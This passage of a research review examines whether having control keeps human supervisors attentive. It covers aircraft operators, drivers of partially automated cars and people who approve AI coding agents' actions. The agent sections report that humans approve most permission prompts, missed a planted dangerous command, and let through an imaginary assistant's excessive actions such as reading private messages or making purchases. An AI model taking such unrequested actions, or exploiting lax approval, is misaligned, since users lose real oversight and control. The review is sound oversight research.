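The estimate covers how much time operators would save but not how they would use it. They might check whether the aircraft was following its path, but Ruff and Calhoun expect them to turn to other vehicles. That is a sensible reason to delegate, and an operator who does so could supervise the whole mission better while paying less attention to any one vehicle.

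Nineteen people who operated uncrewed aircraft also gave positive ratings to a prototype that let them switch between manual control, intermediate levels of automation and spoken commands for whole plays. Their ratings are useful evidence about acceptance, especially because they knew the work. But they had seen only storyboards and a demonstration, so the ratings cannot show whether the prototype would help them catch a failure.

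### Approving actions without noticing the problem

Under management by consent, an operator may have no choice about the level of automation but still controls every action. Airline pilots strongly preferred this arrangement in Olson and Sarter's survey. In an experiment the same two researchers published in 2001, pilots had to consent to actions that the automation proposed, and some of those actions involved conflicts that gave them good reason to refuse. The pilots often approved these actions without noticing the conflict.

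This experiment measured something close to the attentiveness that being in charge is expected to produce, because the pilots had to compare what the automation was going to do with what they wanted. It did not test whether they felt responsible. It shows that authority over each action is not enough to make even professionals check it properly. Consent may still help, since pilots who were not asked at all would have had even less opportunity to object.

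Time pressure is one reason people might consent too easily. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, describe research by Mosier and colleagues in which pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately, because they did not use all the information they had. An operator who has to approve an action within seconds may look only at its most obvious features. She may approve the change she asked for and miss a side effect. Some flight computers, for example, delete altitude restrictions after a runway change.

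### Choosing the level and doing the work

An operator can be in charge of automation without doing any of the task herself, for example if she chooses full automation every morning and spends the day watching a screen. Another operator may have no choice about the level of automation but have to make half of the decisions by hand. Much of the evidence that involvement keeps people alert concerns the second kind of operator, and is easy to mistake for evidence about choice.

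In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied what they called the out-of-the-loop performance problem, in which people who only monitor an automated system struggle when they have to take over. A National Academies committee attributes the problem to poor monitoring (linked to limited vigilance and misplaced trust), too little information from the system, and less engagement when the automation does more. Intermediate levels of automation give people better situation awareness than full automation, but the committee concludes that this is generally not enough to solve the problem.

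A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found a consistent trade-off as automation took on more of the work. People had less workload and performed better in normal operation, but they had less situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed and they had to return to manual control. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

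In one of the experiments behind this concern, described by Chen and colleagues, Manzey and colleagues gave participants an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated system and helped to deal with them. Participants diagnosed faults and responded to messages better with the aid. But about half of them followed it when its diagnosis was wrong, and those who had used the highest level of automation did worse when they returned to manual work. Manzey and colleagues recommended medium levels of automation wherever operators need to keep their manual skills.

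In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested how well 204 students returned to manual control in a simulated air traffic control task. The students had to prevent aircraft from coming too close to each other. For half of them, the automation highlighted all pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging routes, and the students had to work out which pairs were in conflict and separate them. For the other half, the automation resolved the conflicts by itself. In both groups, it missed 6 of the 30 conflicts, and the students had to deal with those alone.

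Students with the more powerful automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, but they did not miss significantly more of them. Students who had been assessing the aircraft themselves may have been faster because they had less catching up to do. They also raised more false alarms, so they may have been faster partly because they were more ready to intervene. Students whose automation normally resolved conflicts may also have waited to see whether it would act. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so they cannot separate these explanations.

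No participant in this experiment chose the level of automation. The students who reacted faster had the same authority to separate aircraft as the others and differed only in how much of the work they had to do. Operators may therefore stay ready to take over because they do some of the work, and choosing the level may help only if it leads them to keep some of that work.

Griffiths and colleagues also asked students about their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement every three minutes. When a student rated her workload one point above her own average on a ten-point scale, her odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of about 1.75. This makes the extra workload in the space-bar experiment more worrying, because if choosing keeps an operator alert but also makes her busier, the added workload may offset the benefit of being alert.

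On the other hand, students were more likely to resolve the conflicts the automation missed when they trusted it more than they usually did. This counts against the idea that greater acceptance always leads to less checking, although in a 2022 study the same researchers had found that rising trust went with slower reactions. They suggest that trust may help when it reflects a better understanding of what the automation will get right. An operator who chooses the automation's settings might well develop that understanding, but the students in these studies had no settings to choose.

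Ruff and Calhoun describe an experiment that shows how hard it is to separate the effects of choosing from the effects of doing. When operators switched from one aircraft's camera to another's, an aid could show them a flight between the two viewpoints to help them get their bearings. In the fully automatic version, the view paused high above the second aircraft for two seconds and then descended. In the semi-automatic version, operators could move the high view around with a joystick and start the descent when they were ready. The results favoured leaving this part to the operator, but Ruff and Calhoun note that a longer automatic pause might have worked just as well. Operators may have benefited from control, from searching the area themselves, or from having more time to look.

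### What the reviews conclude

Reviewers tend to be more positive about operator control than the individual experiments seem to justify. Gloria Calhoun, whose group at the Air Force Research Laboratory carried out some of this work, reviewed comparisons of adaptable and adaptive automation in 2021. According to the National Academies, she found that adaptable automation was generally better on workload, performance and preference, but noted that the research was limited.

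The finding on workload is surprising given the results from Bailey and colleagues. It makes more sense if the type of automatic system used for comparison matters as much as whether operators set the automation themselves. Participants in the process plant study found it harder to work with a system that stepped in when their performance fell than to set the level themselves, while the students with the space bar reported more workload than those with the brain-wave system. An average over such studies therefore depends heavily on which kinds of adaptive automation the researchers tested.

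The National Academies' committee is also cautiously favourable. It says adaptable automation can increase trust, situation awareness and acceptance, and avoids some problems of systems that adjust themselves. But it says busy operators may not have time to change the level, and that doing so can add to their work, as Kirlik argued in 1993. The committee wants more research on the benefits and drawbacks of each approach, and cites a recommendation by Miller and colleagues to combine them.

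The committee expects a benefit mainly because operators who decide on a change can see it coming and prepare for it. They could do this without feeling any more responsible. A system that announced its own changes well in advance might provide much the same benefit, as the messages in the experiments by Le Goff and colleagues did.

The committee also discusses a 2004 experiment by Kaber and Endsley, who found that the level of automation mainly affected situation awareness, while the time people spent under automation mainly affected workload. This might help explain why the space bar did so little for students' awareness, since it let them decide when to have help but the help was always the same. Letting operators decide how much of a task the machine does is more likely to affect their awareness of the situation.

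Newer evidence supports changing levels of automation in general, but is less informative about who should change them. Johnson combined 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 that compared variable automation with fixed automation or manual work. She estimated improvements of about 0.35 standard deviations in task performance and 0.5 in workload. Her estimate for a broad category that included situation awareness and recovery from failures was about 0.3, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.55.

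These estimates combine systems that adjusted themselves with systems that users adjusted, so they cannot show that operators monitor better when they choose the settings. The estimates are also approximate, and they put situation awareness and failure recovery in one category, even though an operator may know exactly what is happening and still be slow to take over.

Johnson suggests that adaptable automation might help operators keep their skills, because they could choose to work by hand when they wanted practice, much as the night shift Bainbridge describes ran its plant manually. But only two of the 35 studies tested people's manual performance after they had worked with variable automation. One found no significant difference from people who had used fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline.

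## Do drivers stay attentive when they are responsible but the car steers?

Drivers often become less attentive when the car steers. In field studies, they eat, groom and use electronic devices more often than when they drive by hand, although they are fully responsible for the car either way. Reminders can bring their eyes back to the road, but more than a quarter of the drivers in one test-track study still hit an obstacle, many because they expected the car to avoid it. Drivers may stay more involved if they can steer without switching the automation off, but the main evidence for this is what car owners say they would do.

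### A duty with little to do

A car with partial driving automation, also called Level 2 automation, controls its speed, its distance from the car ahead and its position in the lane. The driver has to watch the road and take over when the system makes a mistake or meets something it cannot handle. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) stress in *Design intent gets lost in translation* that drivers are as responsible for safety with the automation on as with it off. Mueller works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation.

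The driver therefore has the same assigned duty as in an ordinary car, but on an uneventful trip she causes much less of what happens. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, distinguish responsibility for a task from the authority to take it over or hand it on. A Level 2 driver has plenty of authority, since she can brake or steer whenever she likes, but she lacks a continuous task. They warn that problems arise when a duty is unreasonable, or when tiredness and distraction stop people from keeping it up.

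Steering also helps drivers in a way that watching alone does not. According to *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a driver's gaze normally guides her hands, and automatic steering breaks this link. The paper cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers with automatic steering looked far ahead more often than drivers who steered themselves, but drove less stably when they took over to avoid an obstacle.

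Distraction makes taking over even harder. Merat and Louw describe a simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning. Participants read words on road signs while the car drove, and in one of the two drives they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear shift. In that drive, they took longer to regain control and left their lane more often.

### What drivers do with their freedom

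IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a study in which three groups of drivers drove Volvos equipped with Pilot Assist for a month. The versions of the system differed, but all required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. All three groups engaged in distracting activities more often with Pilot Assist on than off, whether they used it a lot or hardly at all. Two groups were also more likely to be distracted while using it in the second half of the month than in the first.

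Drivers choose when to switch such a system on, and they may do so on easy roads or when they want to eat. The system may therefore not have caused all of the extra distraction. That choice doesn't explain the change over the month as easily, and the change fits an earlier field study. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) suggests that some drivers were "getting lulled into a false sense of security" as they gained experience with the car, although their responsibility had stayed the same since the first day.

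Many owners also misunderstand what their cars require. Mueller and colleagues surveyed 1,260 people who regularly used partial automation in a Tesla, General Motors (GM), Ford or Nissan vehicle. The Tesla and Nissan systems required hands on the wheel, but 45 percent of Tesla owners and 38 percent of Nissan owners thought they could drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer. A third of Nissan owners said they drove with both hands off the wheel most or all of the time. The GM and Ford systems allowed hands-free driving on some roads, but about half of GM and Ford owners thought they could not drive hands-free for as long as 30 seconds.

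The survey also casts some doubt on the idea that drivers accept automation more when they keep some control. Only 13 to 18 percent of each group preferred to be involved in steering, while 66 to 76 percent preferred to let the system handle things. People who thought they drove better than the system were more likely to want to be involved. By contrast, IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* reports that drivers appear to prefer features that keep them engaged. Regular users may have got used to doing less, or bought the system because they wanted to do less.

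### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether better instructions and reminders would keep drivers ready to act. The 106 participants were Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel on a test track while the car followed another vehicle almost faultlessly for half an hour. The vehicle in front then swerved to reveal an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. Participants then had about three seconds to avoid it, although they could also have seen it earlier from a bend, about 14 seconds before they reached it.

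In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions to supervise the car and no reminders. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and the longest glance lasted almost 40 seconds. One driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself in this experiment, and only six drivers steered away.

The other 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves. The instructions told them that they were responsible for safety even with the automation on, and they got a warning if they looked away for too long. Sixty of them had half an hour of training, which explained that the system would not detect objects on the road. Half of these 60 also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

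The reminders worked as intended. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the obstacle, drivers who received them looked at the road 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for drivers in the first experiment. But 21 of the 76 drivers, or 28 percent, still hit the obstacle.

| Training | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written manual | Eyes | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
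| Half-hour course | Eyes | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Half-hour course | Eyes | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Half-hour course | Eyes and hands | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Half-hour course | Eyes and hands | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |

The differences between these groups were not statistically significant, but each group was so small that the study could have detected only a large effect. Still, keeping hands on the wheel was not enough to prevent crashes. Of the nine drivers who crashed after getting reminders about their hands, seven were holding the wheel.

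Many of those who crashed said they had trusted the car or had realised too late that they needed to act. One was about to steer around the bag but held back, thinking the car would do it. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for those who did not. Both groups gave these ratings after the event, so some drivers may have been trying to explain what they had done.

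A driver may feel responsible for watching the road and still rely on the car to avoid what she sees. Victor and colleagues did not measure felt responsibility, so we don't know whether feeling more responsible would have made people act sooner. But the training explained the duty to intervene about as clearly as a carmaker could, and half an hour of faultless driving apparently influenced drivers more. An earlier mistake by the car did not reliably put people on guard either. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the garbage bag appeared. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing about the drift, and five later hit the bag.

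Watching the road does make some difference. In the third experiment, 38 percent of the drivers who crashed had looked away in the last five seconds, compared with 7 percent of those who avoided the obstacle. Nobody faced the obstacle while driving by hand, so the study can't show how many people would have hit it without automation. A few participants also said that hitting the target in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous. Drivers on a public road have much more reason to swerve.

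*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes interviews with some Tesla users who expected the car to make particular mistakes and watched for them. One kept watching a woman waiting at a crossing because the car seemed likely to turn into her. Another braked when the car accelerated towards a moving train. Watching for particular mistakes is easier than watching for anything that might go wrong. But people can only describe the failures they noticed, and one interviewee would have hit an object in the road if a passenger had not pointed it out.

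### Sharing the steering

If drivers stop paying attention because they have nothing to do, one remedy is to let them do some of the steering. In cooperative steering, lane centring stays on while the driver steers within the lane. For example, she can move to the far side of her lane to give a lorry more room. In other designs, lane centring switches off as soon as the driver turns the wheel.

In 2020, IIHS recommended shared control in *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road*, calling for cars to respond to the driver's steering even with lane centring on. It later built this principle into its ratings. Its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) explains that a system may discourage drivers from staying physically involved if it switches off whenever they adjust the wheel. Mueller and colleagues add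 that drivers tend to respond faster when their hands are already on the wheel.

At the time of Mueller and colleagues' survey, the Ford and Nissan systems were cooperative and the Tesla and GM systems were not. Owners watched three videos from the driver's point of view and said what they would do. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, they overtook a pickup whose trailer was close to their lane, and in the third, the pickup swerved in and out of its lane before they passed it. The table gives simple averages for the owners of each type of system.

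| Situation | Would steer to one side: cooperative | Would steer to one side: other | No hands on wheel: cooperative | No hands on wheel: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 22% | 14% | 8% | 8% |
| Steady pickup | 38% | 30% | 6% | 9% |
| Swerving pickup | 43% | 33% | 5% | 10% |

After adjusting for how often people normally drove hands-free, the researchers found that owners of cooperative systems were 48 percent less likely to keep their hands off the wheel near the swerving pickup. The absolute difference was small because about nine in ten owners of the other systems would already have had at least one hand on the wheel. The design may matter most for the few drivers who would otherwise keep their hands off it.

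Drivers also reported what they intended to do, and they may behave differently on the road. Owners had chosen their cars, so those who like to be involved in driving may have preferred a Ford or a Nissan. Mueller and colleagues tried to account for this by adjusting for people's habits and how they would steer without automation, but acknowledge that differences between buyers probably contributed to the results.

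Most owners in all four groups thought their system stayed on while they steered, including those whose system switched off. Believing that they shared control can therefore explain little of the difference between the groups. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller suggests a simpler explanation: "it's a pain to reactivate the system again and again". Cooperative steering may keep drivers engaged by sparing them that small inconvenience when they step in, without making them feel any more responsible.

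Mueller and colleagues say their results support the idea that cooperation can reinforce a driver's sense of responsibility, but the results they cite concern willingness to steer and hold the wheel, not sense of responsibility. The evidence linking cooperation to acceptance is stronger. Owners who thought their system kept helping while they steered, or came back on immediately afterwards, were more likely to like how it responded than owners who thought it switched off.

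Cooperative steering, which stays on while the driver turns the wheel, may do less to keep drivers attentive on long, straight highways. Most of these systems are meant for such roads, where drivers have little reason to steer. Some also resist the driver so strongly that people complain of fighting them. Designers who want drivers to be regularly involved may have to give them a larger share of the steering.

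Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, tested a version in which the driver did most of the steering. Their 31 participants drove in a simulator and changed a CD whenever they heard a long beep. In this backup version, they steered by hand and the automation took over when they looked away for more than 1.5 seconds. In the forced version, the automation steered until they looked away, then made them steer. Participants found the backup version more acceptable, and it reduced their largest deviations from the centre of the lane compared with the forced version.

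The forced version gives drivers control just when they are not looking. Cabrall and colleagues point out that this resembles carmakers' practice of handing control back to inattentive drivers. The experiment does not show that the backup version would keep people attentive, because the researchers told drivers when to look away. On an ordinary drive, people might look away more often if they knew the car would take over.

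### What the safety ratings reward

To test cooperative steering, an IIHS driver gently steers the car to within 30 centimetres of a lane line, holds it there for five seconds and lets go. The car is rated good if lane centring stays on throughout. If it pauses but resumes within three seconds, the rating is acceptable or marginal, depending on whether the car clearly signals the change to the driver. If the driver has to switch it back on, the rating is poor.

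A poor result for cooperative steering adds 10 demerit points, out of 160 across all categories. Poor driver monitoring adds 30, and failing the tests of safety features, such as whether the system works without a seat belt, can add 50. A system needs fewer than 10 points for a good overall rating, so one without cooperative steering cannot be rated good but can still be rated acceptable. IIHS evidently regards shared steering as a useful addition to monitoring and reminders, not a substitute for them.

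Hands-free systems can also earn a good rating. IIHS wants the car to alert a driver when her eyes are off the road or her hands are neither on the wheel nor ready to grab it. Allowing hands off the wheel is sensible, since keeping them on made little difference on the test track. But the rating tests how the car responds to a distracted driver, so it cannot show whether an attentive driver would recognise that she needs to act.

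CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024) reports that IIHS rated one of 14 systems, from Lexus, acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. However, IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* notes that at least one system did well in each category, so carmakers already had the means to improve.

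Euro NCAP, Europe's crash-test programme, also assesses shared control. Its *Assisted Driving* protocol lists "driving collaboration" under driver engagement, next to driver monitoring, and covers steering assistance separately. This implies that collaboration is meant to keep the driver involved. According to CarExpert's *2026 ANCAP safety protocols are here*, the 2026 tests that Australasia's programme uses also measure how much effort a driver needs to override an unwarranted intervention by the car.

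### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and step in if necessary, but the operator was watching television on her phone, according to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*.

The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But it also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little to prevent complacency. Arizona's weak oversight of automated vehicle testing also contributed.

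This operator's duty was even clearer than an ordinary driver's, since watching the road was her job, but it did not keep her attentive. One crash cannot show how often operators looked away, or whether she felt responsible and gave in to boredom anyway. It does show that relying on one person's sense of duty is dangerous when nobody checks whether she is watching.

### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a system's failure on a human operator who had little control over the system. The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

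The driving evidence supports her argument only if it shows that drivers get the blame and that they could have done little to prevent the crash. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* supports the first point, reporting that people blame these drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably avoid. The paper argues that judgements of guilt should take account of a driver's ability to respond, which long periods of supervision reduce.

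Drivers can struggle to take over when the automation fails. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study with 32 drivers, the automation reached its limits in a bend, and no driver stayed out of the oncoming lane. They responded late partly because they needed time to get their hands back on the wheel. In a second test, the car braked hard for no reason. Drivers could override this by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 did not, even though half of the group had received the kind of information found in a car manual.

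A court that blamed one of these drivers for crossing the line would be punishing her for something every driver in the study did. Elish's argument fits this case well, but it fits the test-track crashes less well because 72 percent of drivers avoided the obstacle. Those who hit it had enough control to avoid it, but the car's good performance had given them a reason not to intervene.

The operator in the Tempe crash could probably have prevented the death or made the collision less severe if she had been watching, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had given her a job that decades of research on monitoring suggested people would do badly. Investigators criticised both, but prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

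A driver who trusts the car completely does not expect to crash or to be blamed for a crash, so the prospect of blame gives her little reason to pay attention, though it might motivate other drivers. When the garbage bag appeared, the drivers who thought the car would deal with it were the ones who most needed a reason to act.

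## Does approving an AI system's work keep people attentive to it?

Having to approve an AI system's work keeps people involved but often doesn't keep them attentive. In a test with more than 1,000 people, fewer than one in seven refused a clearly dangerous command. People seem to examine plans more closely than single actions, and to pay more attention to requests they can easily understand. Their attention may therefore depend more on what they have to approve, and how often, than on having the final say.

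### Two ways to supervise an agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out many steps by itself. Someone might ask a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to fix a website's payment page. The agent searches the files, changes some of them, runs commands and tests the result. While doing this, it might delete something important or send private data to the wrong place.

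A user can supervise an AI agent by approving each action. The agent stops and shows a permission prompt, such as a request to run a particular command, and the user accepts or refuses. This is called management by consent. In management by exception, the user instead switches on automatic approval and interrupts the agent when something looks wrong.

In practice, people combine these. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), a study of software developers, describes oversight as a changing set of practices that begins when developers configure the agent and continues while they verify its work. A developer might put some folders off limits, let the agent run for half an hour, and then decide whether to accept the finished change. Accepting it is also a form of consent, but it covers hundreds of steps at once.

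### What usage records show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code, which by default required them to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 percent among people with around 10 sessions.

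Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step but keep monitoring and intervene when necessary. But The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, though experienced users still let more than nine in ten turns run without interruption.

An interruption also doesn't always mean that someone caught a mistake. In about 32 percent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user already had enough help to continue alone. The records also don't show the attention of someone who watches closely but sees nothing wrong, because that person has no reason to interrupt.

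Another weakness of the comparison between new and experienced users is that it covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before the report appeared in February therefore averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been unusually willing to trust the agent from the start. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

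In Anthropic's data on agents that other companies build with its models, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. An AI model estimated these figures, and it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

Counting interventions can mislead in experiments too. *The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance* (Qasemzadeh, 2026), a master's project, analysed how 160 people registered for exams on a mock website. Some chose the exams by hand, while others started from the software's suggestion or selection. Those with more help intervened fewer times, although the share who intervened at all did not differ significantly. The count included people's edits to their own choices, so it fell partly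 because those with more help had less to fill in.

### Accepting nearly everything

Claude Code's users accept 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone does not show that they are careless, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect supervisor would accept 99.9 percent. To find out whether people read the prompts, researchers have to include a dangerous one and see whether users reject it.

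Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Those who reached 50 prompts may have included more of the fastest clickers, so repetition may not explain all of the decline. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. Even so, if an independent study found that people caught the danger at twice the 13.6 percent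 rate reported here, most would still have missed it.

People treat plans differently, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude Code presents for approval. They may often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, even if they found no error, but they must have read enough of it to have a preference. Users also know what they want and can judge a plan against it. This fits Miller's argument that people who delegate can compare what happens with what they asked for, whereas they may learn little from a single command about where the work is going.

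In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission prompts, then surveyed 115. About 48 percent of survey respondents believed they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee complained that reading every request defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

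About 77 percent of respondents said they looked more carefully when an agent asked to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent said they did so when a request was unexpected. Checking some requests more closely than others is a reasonable use of limited attention, and by Moray and Inagaki's standard it need not count as complacency. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment accepted a dangerous command far more often than these answers suggest. People may overestimate how reliably they recognize risky requests.

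Some people want more control so that they can pay less attention, which is the opposite of the expectation that control makes people more attentive. In the survey, 56 percent wanted finer control over what agents could do or use. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to watch them constantly. This is sensible, since an agent that cannot reach the customer database needs less watching.

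### Writing the rules yourself

A user who sets an AI agent's permission rules has adaptable automation, because she decides in advance how much the agent may do alone. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this arrangement with two others. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

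One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and left the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, for the participant to decide. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Average number of prompts | Excessive actions blocked |
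|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| AI model decides what to ask about | 10.0 | 54% |
| Participant's own rules | 10.9 | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When the assistant asked, they approved 67 percent of the excessive actions, compared with 40 percent in the group that approved everything individually. This may be partly because participants who chose "never" saw fewer prompts, which left more of the decisions to people who were less cautious to begin with. But that cannot explain the whole difference, because the table also includes the actions that "never" rules blocked.

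Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this explanation. All three groups rated their control as high, and the ratings did not differ reliably between those who wrote rules and the others. So participants who let through three-fifths of the excessive actions felt about as much in control as those who let through two-fifths.

Yan added some participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison. The assistant also had no access to anyone's real money or messages, and some of the excessive actions were arguably helpful. In the group whose approval was required for every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, they allowed only 32 percent of the excessive ones.

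These people did much better than Anthropic's testers, most of whom let a dangerous command through. They had only 18 decisions to make, and the prompts described familiar actions in plain language. The problem with reading someone's bank transactions is easier to see than a problem in a line of computer code. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but the number of prompts and their wording probably both matter.

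### Reviewing more code than people can read

Software companies have long required new code to be reviewed by a second person. A developer submits a pull request, a proposed change to a program, and a colleague can comment on it before approving it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, tracked this practice at a software company that encouraged its developers to use AI. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged into the program per engineer.

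By the end, about 90 percent of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The total number of pull requests was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
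| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with comments fell by almost half, but the total number with comments probably rose by about two-thirds because there were so many more pull requests. Reviewers appear to have kept trying, but they seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and the AI tools produced more code than they could review carefully.

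Reviewers did not treat AI-written code more casually. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. Those written by AI received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from first review to merging. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes another study, which analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code. But the paper also cites evidence that many AI-generated pull requests get no review at all.

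Review records can't show how attentive reviewers were. A reviewer may read a good change carefully and approve it without comment, or comment on a variable name without having understood the rest. The company also began approving some changes automatically near the end, so part of the fall in human review resulted from a management decision. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which could mean that less human review did little harm, or that nobody had yet noticed the faults. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality but could not rule out slower damage.

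Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study, which gives slightly more direct evidence of attention. In it, developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. Their stated intentions also differed from their behavior.

### Checking the work and missing the fault

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people check an agent's work when it contains a known fault. Thirty-six people who could program in Python each did six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden fault. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

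In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. A participant could discover this error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal the error.

Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults. Most participants checked the code, as the table shows, but many of their checks could not have exposed the fault.

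| How far participants got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Checked something that could go wrong in that particular task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it this way | 26 |

Participants fixed two more by inspecting and editing the code directly. In five tasks, they had evidence of the fault in front of them and did not recognise it, much like the pilots who approved conflicting actions in Olson and Sarter's consent experiment. Measures of where participants looked did not reliably distinguish those who fixed a fault from those who missed it.

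Participants could also be confident in the code without having fixed the fault. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the fault or failed to fix it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 for the faults they fixed and 3.5 for those they did not. They also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the fault (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 for the others), although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

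A visible failure may briefly make people more attentive. When a task with a hidden fault came straight after one that failed the automatic check, participants fixed 12 of 24 faults. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is only weak evidence that one success is enough to restore trust.

Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28 percent in the first half to 51 percent in the second. They did not check more often, but more of their checks revealed the fault. Practice could explain some of this improvement, but learning that their earlier checks had failed may have taught participants more than a general warning could.

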